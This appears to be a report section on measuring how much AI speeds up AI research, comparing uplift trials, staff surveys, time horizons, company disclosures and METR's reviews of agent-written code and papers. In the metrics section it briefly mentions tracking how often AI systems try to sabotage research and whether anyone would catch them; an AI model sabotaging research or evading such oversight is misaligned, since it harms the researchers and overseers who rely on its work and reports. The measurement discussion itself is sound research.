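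The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a six-point scale. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and much like their own early ones, but the problems came later. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few signals that might reveal a change in the data and, when these failed, wrote a paper arguing that no such signal would help. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

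An AI reviewer that saw only the finished drafts gave the agents plenty of warning. It never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the objections that the authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started again with a new approach. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate. An agent that wrote acceptable papers half the time would still fail both tests a quarter of the time. The graders knew AI had written the papers, and had already answered the questions their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some core team members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But with scores this low, a somewhat more lenient grader would probably still have rejected both papers. A second attempt at the question about tables, with GPT-5.6 Sol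 and different agent software, ran into most of the same problems, so the software is unlikely to be the main cause of the failures.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI count

AI companies can observe far more research than two papers contain. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that in August Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI R&D work, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic calls this level AL4, and it includes human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

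A model may be too generous when it rates work by models like itself. If it was equally generous in both months, the level could be wrong, but its generosity wouldn't explain the rise. It is harder to know what the rise means for people's work. Suppose staff led 100 pieces of work in February and the same number in August, when Claude led another 35. Claude's share would be 35 out of 135, or 26%, even though it had taken over no one's work. The company would be producing 35% more if those 35 were as valuable as the rest, but it would have gained very little if they were mostly dashboards.

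OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those whose outcome was uncertain.

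The company estimates that agents completed 35% of tasks of that length without help. If both figures cover the same tasks, agents with some help from people must have succeeded on more than 70%. OpenAI says agents need more steering as tasks become more complex, so tasks that take days probably need even more help.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. People still chose the research priorities and judged the results, and high-level planning made up only a minimal share of what the agents wrote. Counting an agent's day as equal to a person's, which would imply that the workforce had quadrupled, would therefore overstate the agents' contribution. They can fairly be called "interns", but most of their successes weren't autonomous.

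### Code that passes its tests

In software, too, a result can pass an automatic check and still fall short of what people need. METR has tested this twice by having people review code that agents wrote on their own.

| | First check | Second check |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 18, from two projects in METR's first developer trial | 95, from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified |
| Models | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Five, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 |
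| Reviewers | METR's staff | Four maintainers of the projects |
| Code that passed the tests but wasn't good enough to merge | All four examples reviewed | About half, after adjusting for maintainers' inconsistency |

In the first check, reported in METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent attempted tasks that had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours on average. Its code passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of attempts. METR reviewed 15 attempts, including four that had passed, and found none ready to merge. The four passing attempts all lacked adequate tests of their own, and most had poor documentation or formatting. METR estimated that a person would need another 26 minutes to make each of the four usable.

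The second check, by METR (2026), was larger and more careful. The maintainers reviewed 296 pieces of AI-written code and 47 human-written changes that their projects had accepted, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They would have merged only 68% of the human-written changes. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% merge rate gets a score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automatic tests.

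Some of the rejected code didn't fix the problem or broke something else, while some was just untidy. A developer might correct untidy code in minutes, or ask the agent to. The agents got only one attempt, whereas people usually revise their code after a review. METR also thinks better instructions could remove many of the faults. The result suggests that a benchmark score of 60% doesn't mean 60% of real problems solved, but it doesn't show how much the same models could do with a person's feedback.

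### From weak autonomy to small uplift

AI that can't complete research alone could still speed researchers up a lot if the work it fails at doesn't take up most of their time and they can separate that work from the work it does well.

Neither assumption follows from the failure of the two papers. The agents engineered well but chose their experiments badly. A researcher who chose the experiments herself and left the engineering to an agent could avoid many of those mistakes and finish far sooner, as in the earlier example of assistants that tripled a laboratory's output. Kirgis and colleagues didn't test this arrangement, and they accept that AI might accelerate research even if it can't do open-ended projects.

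Anthropic staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Yet METR's best estimate was that progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI.

This counterexample depends on staff accounts and on an uncertain estimate of the cause. It also comes from a company whose models do very well on hours-long tasks with checkable results, so "weak autonomy" here means failing at the hardest and vaguest work. The counterexample therefore doesn't show that an AI that fails at almost everything could double a laboratory's progress. But even very limited tools can help somewhat, as Copilot did in the field experiments by Cui and colleagues, where the gain was 26%.

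The inference matters for safety because it could lead a company to overlook the risk of AI accelerating research before fully automating it. METR found that Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report did not address this possibility.

### From strong autonomy to large uplift

An AI that can do an hour's work alone may not save people time. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour, but developers using it and similar models in METR's first trial took 19% longer than without AI.

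A simple calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose a developer gives every task to an agent first, and does the task by hand if the agent fails:

average time with AI = c + (1 − p) × T

Here T is the time the task takes by hand, p is the chance that the agent's result is usable, and c is the time the developer spends on instructions, waiting and checking. A model with a one-hour horizon might succeed at about a third of two-hour tasks. If c is 30 minutes, the average time is 30 + 80 = 110 minutes, slightly less than the 120 minutes the task takes by hand. Small changes can turn this gain into a loss, and each of the four main explanations for the slowdown affects a different part of the calculation.

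**Unstated quality standards** reduce p. If half of the results that pass the tests aren't good enough to merge, p falls from a third to a sixth and the average rises to 130 minutes. METR's two checks are direct evidence for this, and the first used tasks from the trial itself. But poor quality probably can't explain the whole slowdown. METR estimated that the 15 attempts it reviewed, including those that failed the tests, would take 42 minutes to fix on average. The tasks took people about 78 minutes, so fixing the agent's code would take 36 minutes less. For AI to make such a task 19% slower, the developer would have to spend about 50 more minutes on instructions, waiting, reading and dead ends. The real repairs might have taken longer than METR estimated, because its reviewers could compare the agent's code with the finished human version.

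**Knowledge of a large codebase** reduces T. METR bases its time horizons on how long tasks take people who are new to them, while the trial's developers knew their projects well. If a developer's experience cuts a two-hour task to one hour but the agent still succeeds on only a third of attempts, the average time with AI is 30 + 40 = 70 minutes, compared with 60 minutes by hand.

Later evidence on this explanation is mixed. In METR's 2025 check, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests about as often as its time horizon would predict. If experience had made the tasks much quicker for the maintainers than for a newcomer, the agent should have done worse. However, the 95% interval ran from 19% to 57%. With the slope used in the earlier example, a model with a one-hour horizon would still pass about 19% of the time if a newcomer needed four times as long as the maintainers. The check therefore can't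 rule out a large advantage from experience. He and colleagues found a clear gain from AI in newer code and only a small, uncertain one in older code, which supports the explanation. In METR's second trial, however, the developers who returned from the first seemed to gain more than the new recruits, some of whom worked on smaller and newer projects. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the intervals overlap and both groups held tasks back.

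**Time spent reviewing** increases c. The trial's developers spent about 9% of their time on AI-allowed tasks checking and cleaning up AI output, or roughly 11 minutes of a two-hour task. That is too little to explain the slowdown alone, but review time may have become more important since. Human review became the constraint as Claude came to write most of Anthropic's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Reviewers at the company He and colleagues studied commented on a smaller share of changes, which can save time but at some risk to quality. Checking research takes even longer. Each of the two agent-written papers would have needed an expert's careful reading, even though both turned out to be useless.

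**The choice of tasks** determines which values of p and T apply. Suppose half of all tasks are of a kind where the agent succeeds two thirds of the time, and the other half are of a kind where it always fails. Using the agent for every task takes 110 minutes on average, as before. Using it only for the first kind takes an average of 70 minutes for those tasks and 120 for the others, or 95 overall. Developers in the first trial were free to use AI selectively like this, but they didn't know well enough where it would help. In the second trial, many developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR quotes one who compared working the old way to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to an Uber.

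OpenAI's records also suggest that researchers have learned where to use agents. Agent use for technical help and for monitoring training runs grew notably between January and August 2026, and the company's agents succeed alone particularly often at monitoring. People also take on "Cadillac tasks", which raise their speed more than the value of their work. This problem differs from the early slowdown, since the trial had fixed the tasks in advance, but it can also leave a large gap between what AI can do and how much people gain.

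The direct evidence is strongest for the quality standards, but all four explanations are probably partly right. The later trial, with better models, pointed towards a speed-up, so greater autonomy may have brought greater uplift. But nobody could have predicted from a model's time horizon even whether the effect in early 2025 would be positive.

### From large uplift to imminent autonomy

AI could multiply researchers' output many times over and still depend on them. If the uplift comes only from AI taking over more of each project, researchers whose output doubles still do half of the old work on each project, and those whose output quadruples still do a quarter. At twelve times, the figure Anthropic's staff reported for their best model, a project that once took thirty days would still need two and a half days of someone's time. Those days could include the decisions that AI is worst at,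 such as giving up on a method that isn't working.

A better argument is that faster progress would bring autonomy sooner. If AI doubles the pace of progress, improvements that would have taken six years, including those needed for autonomy, arrive in three. But this works only if the abilities AI still lacks improve along with the rest, and judgement about research could lag behind performance on the checkable tasks that dominate Anthropic's index.

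AI reviewers might help close that gap. In the test with the two papers, they recognised many faults that the agents couldn't fix. Developers could use a reliable reviewer to train agents in research judgement, much as they now use automatic tests to train them in coding. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but point out that both papers were bad, so the reviewers might reject everything. One of the outside review tools, however, recommended accepting early drafts. An experiment that mixed good unpublished papers with bad ones could show whether AI reviewers can tell them apart.

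Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolates from Anthropic's data and projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The data track the share of work that Claude leads, which is a measure of autonomy. That share could keep rising quickly, or its growth could slow once only the vaguest work remains. Still, it is a better basis for predicting autonomy than a large uplift, which Anthropic could have reached mostly through faster engineering.

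### What a score can rule out

Anthropic writes that public benchmarks "can't reveal" how much AI is speeding up AI development. These benchmarks can still rule some things out, depending on what they contain.

If an agent scores badly on complete research projects after a serious attempt to get the best out of it, a company can't yet leave such projects to it, but could still be making progress twice as fast with its help. A low score on short, well-specified tasks is more informative about uplift, because it means people can't be saving much time by handing over such tasks whole. They might still gain from suggestions, explanations or help finding a bug.

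A high score on short tasks rules out the simplest reason for a small uplift, that the AI can't do the work. It doesn't rule out a slowdown, because it leaves out the time people spend writing instructions and checking results, and the scoring program may accept results that people would reject. To connect scores with uplift, Chan and colleagues recommend tracking how researchers divide their time, among other measures. A company that did this could see whether higher-scoring agents were freeing its researchers from engineering or giving them more code to check.

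A high score on complete projects, judged by experts, would be the best evidence of uplift. Suppose a project takes a researcher thirty days, and she needs three days to decide whether an agent's version is any good. If one version in ten is good, she spends thirty days finding it and saves no time. If half are good, she gets five good projects in the same thirty days. She would still need enough chips for all ten attempts, and the agents' projects would have to be as valuable as her own.

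## Whether uplift is harder and slower to measure than autonomy

It is common to think that companies can measure autonomy quickly and credibly, while uplift is slow to measure and the results are hard to trust. The argument for this view has five premises:

1. Measuring uplift requires an estimate of what people would have done without AI, and measuring autonomy does not.
2. People increasingly refuse to work without AI, so researchers lose their comparison group.
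3. Gains on individual tasks don't add up to a gain in research progress.
4. Uplift studies take months, while a new model is soon overtaken.
5. The best evidence is inside companies that have reasons to withhold it or colour it.

Each premise contains some truth, but several of them apply to autonomy too.

### Counterfactuals and human baselines

Evaluators can confirm that an AI did something without knowing how well a person would have done it. When Claude Opus 4.8 made the NanoGPT speedrun's training code 1.5% faster, METR only had to rerun the code to check the speedup. An uplift study can't have a researcher repeat a project without AI for comparison, because the researcher would already have learned from doing it the first time.

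But METR did need people to judge whether a 1.5% gain was worth its cost. Time horizons and expenditure horizons both compare AI with human work, and there is little data on how long people take to do long tasks. In January 2026, METR's time-horizon tests included 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of them and relied on estimates for the other 26. If those estimates were twice the true times, a model that failed only on the longest tasks would get a horizon about twice as long as it should. Having three people attempt each of the 26 tasks would take at least 624 hours, which would cost about $94,000 at $150 an hour.

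Still, METR can time a task once and use the result for every later model. Reusing the no-AI half of an uplift trial is riskier because, as Chan and colleagues point out, people's performance is harder to reproduce than an AI's, and participants differ in skill. Suppose a company timed its staff without AI in 2025 and compared the results with AI-assisted work in 2027. If AI made no difference but the 2027 staff were 20% faster for other reasons, the company would still credit AI with a speed-up of 1.2.

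A human baseline also can't show how well people work with AI. In its speedrun study, METR sketched a hypothetical curve for people who use AI and choose well when to use it. In theory, they should do better than either people or AI alone. The Decoder reports that measuring this properly would require a controlled experiment in which the same researchers work with and without AI. METR thinks this would be hard to organise but extremely informative.

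The first premise is therefore right about the simplest autonomy claim, that a model can do a particular task. It is less convincing for Anthropic's and Google's autonomy conditions, which compare the cost of AI with the cost of staff. A company knows what it pays its researchers, but to make this comparison it would also have to know how long they would have taken to do the AI's work.

### When nobody wants to work without AI

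In METR's second trial, some developers declined to take part and others held back tasks because they didn't want to work without AI. Researchers could avoid much of this problem by randomising between an older model and a newer one. For example, a company could give a new internal model to half its teams a few weeks before the others, so nobody would have to give up a tool they already had.

Such a trial measures only how much faster staff work with the newer model than with the older one. If staff are 1.5 times as fast with the older model and 1.8 times as fast with the newer one, the trial will show a speed-up of 1.2 times. It will show the same result if the true figures are 3 and 3.6.

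The difference may also be hard to detect. If tasks vary as much as they did in METR's first trial, detecting a 1.2x speed-up takes about 360 tasks, nearly five times as many as detecting a 1.5x speed-up. Researchers could compare much older models with the newest ones to get a larger effect, but then staff would again have to give up tools they rely on.

A company could instead run a trial comparing each new model with the previous one, then multiply the speed-ups. Four successive speed-ups of 1.2 would make people about 2.1 times as fast as they were with the first model. The errors would also compound, so if each trial were as precise as METR's first, the 95% interval for the total would run from about 1.5 to 2.8. The total would not include any speed-up from the first model itself.

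For OpenAI's High level, though, a comparison between models is the right one, because the policy defines that level by how much a model helps researchers relative to 2024, when they already had some AI tools. No one would have to work without AI, but half of the participants would have to go back to 2024 tools, which they might dislike almost as much.

Companies can also ask people how much they value their tools without taking the tools away. In OpenAI's November update on research acceleration, the median answer from its researchers was that they would trade 30% of their team's compute to keep frontier coding agents for three months. In a separate question about headcount, the median answer was 40% of the team.

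These answers imply a surprisingly small gain. In Greenblatt's formula, losing 30% of experiment compute slows research progress to 0.7^0.45, or 85%, of its old pace. A labour acceleration of about 1.34 would offset this. If a team with agents and 60% of its staff does as well as the full team without agents, the parallel labour acceleration is 1/0.6, or 1.67. Assuming again that doubling the staff helps as much as making everyone 1.4 times faster, this corresponds to a serial acceleration of about 1.3.

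The agreement between 1.34 and 1.3 is encouraging, but both figures come from hypothetical questions. Researchers may name a lower share of headcount because they don't want to lose colleagues. They may also imagine falling back on older agents, so their answers would cover only part of the gain from AI. Even so, the answers are far below the productivity multiples that Anthropic's staff report. Asking people what they would give up may lead them to think harder about the value of their work.

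### From tasks to research progress

If a trial found that AI sped up coding tasks by a factor of 1.5, a company could infer little from this about its overall progress, which also depends on how much of its research is coding and how much that research relies on chips.

Chan and colleagues also describe how AI could take over most research tasks while progress still depended on one human activity, such as setting the research direction. Suppose a project takes 30 days of work and AI comes to do 27 days of it. Each researcher can then finish at most ten projects in the time one used to take. If AI takes over the last three days too, only compute limits the number of projects. AI's share of the work has risen only from 90% to 100%, so someone tracking that share would have little warning of how large the change would be.

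A company can measure the pace of progress directly instead of adding up tasks, as METR did for Anthropic, but the size of the estimated speedup then depends on how the analysis is done, and its cause is even less certain. Lorica reports that METR's main estimate of 1.9 ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

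This answers the third premise well for the three safety-policy conditions that concern the pace of progress, since a company has to measure that pace anyway. It works less well for uplift, because measuring uplift requires determining how much of the pace is due to AI.

The premise also distinguishes uplift from autonomy less than it seems to, because benchmark tasks don't add up to the work of a research staff either. A company that wants to show its AI could replace all its researchers has to extrapolate at least as far as one that wants to estimate how much its AI speeds them up.

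### Months of study and weeks at the top

The fourth premise is about speed. According to Epoch AI, the median time a model stays at the top is about seven weeks. Most of the known uplift studies have taken longer than that:

| Measurement | Dates or length |
|---|---|
| METR's first developer trial | Data from February to June 2025, results in July 2025 |
| METR's second developer trial | Began in August 2025, results in February 2026 |
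| METR's survey of technical workers | February to April 2026, results in May |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | 12 August to 29 October 2026, results on 5 November |
| METR's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 | Ten business days |
| Agents' attempts to write research papers | Six days each, plus a one-day extension |
| One attempt at the NanoGPT speedrun | Up to five days |

The first trial collected data for about five months, long enough for about three models to lead in turn at Epoch's median. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the assessment of Anthropic occupied about two and a half full-time people. Over 11 weeks, that is about six months' work for one person. Anthropic was finishing training new models during the assessment, according to The Indian Express. METR could include them because it used the company's own data,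 so the assessment was more up to date than its length suggests.

Some uplift studies can be quick. METR's (2026) survey took about three months, but it had to find 349 people at many organisations. A company can poll its own staff in days. A trial can also be quick if the tasks are short and the effect is large. Detecting a speed-up of 1.5 times requires 75 tasks, which 25 researchers could finish in a day or two if each did three two-hour tasks. METR's trials took months largely because volunteers chose their own tasks from their own projects.

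An old result that showed a speedup can still give a rough lower limit on the current speedup, since staff who were twice as fast with last spring's models are unlikely to be slower with this autumn's. A result that showed no gain is less useful, because newer models may now speed staff up.

Autonomy is also slow to measure if evaluators have to build the test first. After METR's existing tasks became too short for the best models in May 2026, Kinniment and colleagues took six months to publish results on longer tasks. They reported that abilities relevant to AI research were "getting harder to measure". METR's speedrun study needed interviews and estimates of human effort for dozens of past improvements, and it didn't include three newer models that were out by the time it was published. Evaluators can get results in days only if they already have a benchmark that isn't saturated.

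For long research projects, however, uplift is slower to measure. If a project takes a researcher four weeks without AI, the no-AI half of the trial takes at least four weeks. An agent can attempt the same project in a few days, and many copies can work at once. Researchers had spent months on the two NeurIPS questions, but the agents finished their own papers within a week. This difference will probably grow as AI gets faster, because people working without it will still take as long as they do now.

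### Evidence inside the companies

The fifth premise is that companies have the best evidence and reasons to share it selectively. Chan and colleagues note that a company will probably share strong benchmark results to attract customers and recruits, but might leave out weak ones. However, it might also understate how much of its research AI does, for fear that the government will intervene.

Anthropic's August Risk Report said "less than a factor of 2" when the private figures implied 1.97. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that the private report described its central estimate as more likely too high than too low. But the private report also stated that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Leaving out the number and the company's doubts made the result look more clearly below the threshold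 than Anthropic believed it was.

Outside reviewers can correct this kind of impression if companies give them access. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to regularly assess whole companies rather than single models. METR would base these assessments partly on information it requested from the companies, and combine them into a public assessment of the industry.

In its assessment of Anthropic, METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but can't judge it for themselves. Anthropic said that publishing everything could speed up its competitors. Full publication might not have settled the matter, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were uncertain about it.

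METR also did not have unrestricted use of Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica, so it depended on the company's own measurements. A company can also keep evidence private without redacting anything. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found no specific redactions to comment on in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, but the Risk Report relied heavily on evidence that was never public, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

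Secrecy is a smaller problem for measuring autonomy than for measuring uplift, because anyone can test a released model without knowing how the company's researchers use it. But the models a company uses to speed up its own research are unreleased, and measuring either uplift or autonomy for those models requires the company's cooperation.

### What companies could track

Many of these difficulties come from a lack of routine data. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics that companies could collect. Four concern only human oversight of AI, such as how often AI systems try to sabotage research and whether anyone would catch them. The table shows the other ten, how feasible Chan and colleagues judge each to be, and the difficulty it could ease.

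| What a company would track | Feasibility | What it would help with |
|---|---|---|
| AI's scores on AI research tasks | High | Speed, for autonomy only |
| People alone, AI alone, and people with AI on the same tasks | Moderate | The missing counterfactual |
| Compute needed to reach a fixed score | Moderate to high | Measuring progress without adding up tasks |
| Staff views on AI use and productivity | High | Speed |
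| AI's part in high-stakes research decisions | Low to moderate | Finding the tasks that still depend on people |
| How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Getting from tasks to research output |
| Number and performance of researchers | Moderate to high | Separating AI from hiring |
| How compute is divided among activities | Moderate to high | Separating AI from extra chips |
| Compute as a share of AI R&D spending | High | Speed, since the accounts already exist |
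| What AI may do with and without human approval | Moderate to high | Showing how much autonomy AI has in practice |

These metrics would do most to weaken the third premise. Time records are useful because Kwa's simplest estimate of labour acceleration at Anthropic doubles if coding made up two thirds of the job instead of one third. Records from before coding agents arrived would have shown which fraction to use. Chan and colleagues suggest software that uses AI to classify the activity on a researcher's screen, though it would miss time spent thinking about an experiment away from the screen.

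Starting records now would still help, because in Kwa's model the share of time researchers currently spend coding is evidence of how easily code can replace their other work.

Tracking compute efficiency would make progress easier to follow. If a company can reach last year's score with half the compute, its efficiency has doubled. The measure doesn't show whether AI caused the improvement, or whether the best achievable score has risen. Records of hiring and compute would narrow down the causes, because a company could see whether progress sped up when AI use rose or when new chips arrived.

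The fourth premise would be weaker if companies ran surveys regularly and reported their spending. OpenAI has begun to publish such figures. Its median researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October 2026, up 62% from September. If a researcher costs the company $2,000 a day, the agents' share of the combined cost rose from about 43% to 55% in a month. Researchers are relying more on agents, but they may also be wasting more. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that compute's share of spending could rise because of waste, larger training runs or higher prices.

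The proposals for the fifth premise are about who collects and sees the numbers. Companies could share sensitive figures only with auditors or governments, or let an outside body run their surveys with standard questions. Outsiders could estimate the number of researchers from sources such as LinkedIn. Governments could publish totals for the whole industry, but with only three or four large companies in the total, each could subtract its own figure and learn much about its rivals. OpenAI goes further, arguing that the law should require AI companies to track and publicly report signs that AI is speeding up its own development.

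The most useful data for separating causes are among the hardest to share. Chan and colleagues rate data on how a company divides its compute as highly sensitive, because they reveal to rivals how much compute the company has and how productively it uses that compute.

The metrics do little to address the first two premises. Only the comparison of people with and without AI supplies a counterfactual, and it would face the same refusals as METR's second trial. Many of the other metrics are lagging indicators, which show a change only after it has happened.

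### The methods compared

The methods have different biases, so a company could learn more by using several on the same people. Suppose a trial gives a speed-up of 1.3, and a survey of the same staff on the same kind of work gives 2. If the main biases are that staff kept the tasks where AI helps most out of the trial and overestimated their speed-up in the survey, the true speed-up is probably between the two.

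| Method | What it measures | Time needed | Access needed | Main bias and its direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial with and without AI | Task speed-up | Months so far, days for short tasks inside a company | Volunteers or staff | People hold back tasks where AI helps most, so too low |
| Trial of older and newer models | Difference in speed between the models | Similar, but more tasks if the difference is small | Volunteers or staff, and both models | Leaves out the gain from the older model, so too low for total uplift |
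| Staff survey | People's own estimate of their uplift | Days to months | Staff | People overrate AI's help, so too high |
| Code counts | Volume of output | Days, if records exist | Company records | Includes wordy and little-used code, so too high |
| Agent transcripts | Time saved on work done with agents | Weeks | Transcripts | Includes tasks people would otherwise have skipped, so too high |
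| Pace of progress | Improvement in models from all causes | Several models over six months to a year | Public scores, or internal ones for unreleased models | Includes causes other than AI, so usually too high for AI's effect |
| Time horizon | Length of task that AI can complete alone | Days to weeks, months to add longer tasks | The model | Tasks have easily checked answers, so too high for open-ended research |
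| Expenditure horizon | Budget at which AI and people achieve the same gain | Days for each attempt, months to build | The model, and records of human effort | Probably underestimates the cost of human work, so too low |
| Expert grading of whole projects | Whether AI can do open-ended research alone | About a week for the AI, plus grading | The model, unpublished questions and experts | Graders may mark down work they know is by AI, so possibly too low |
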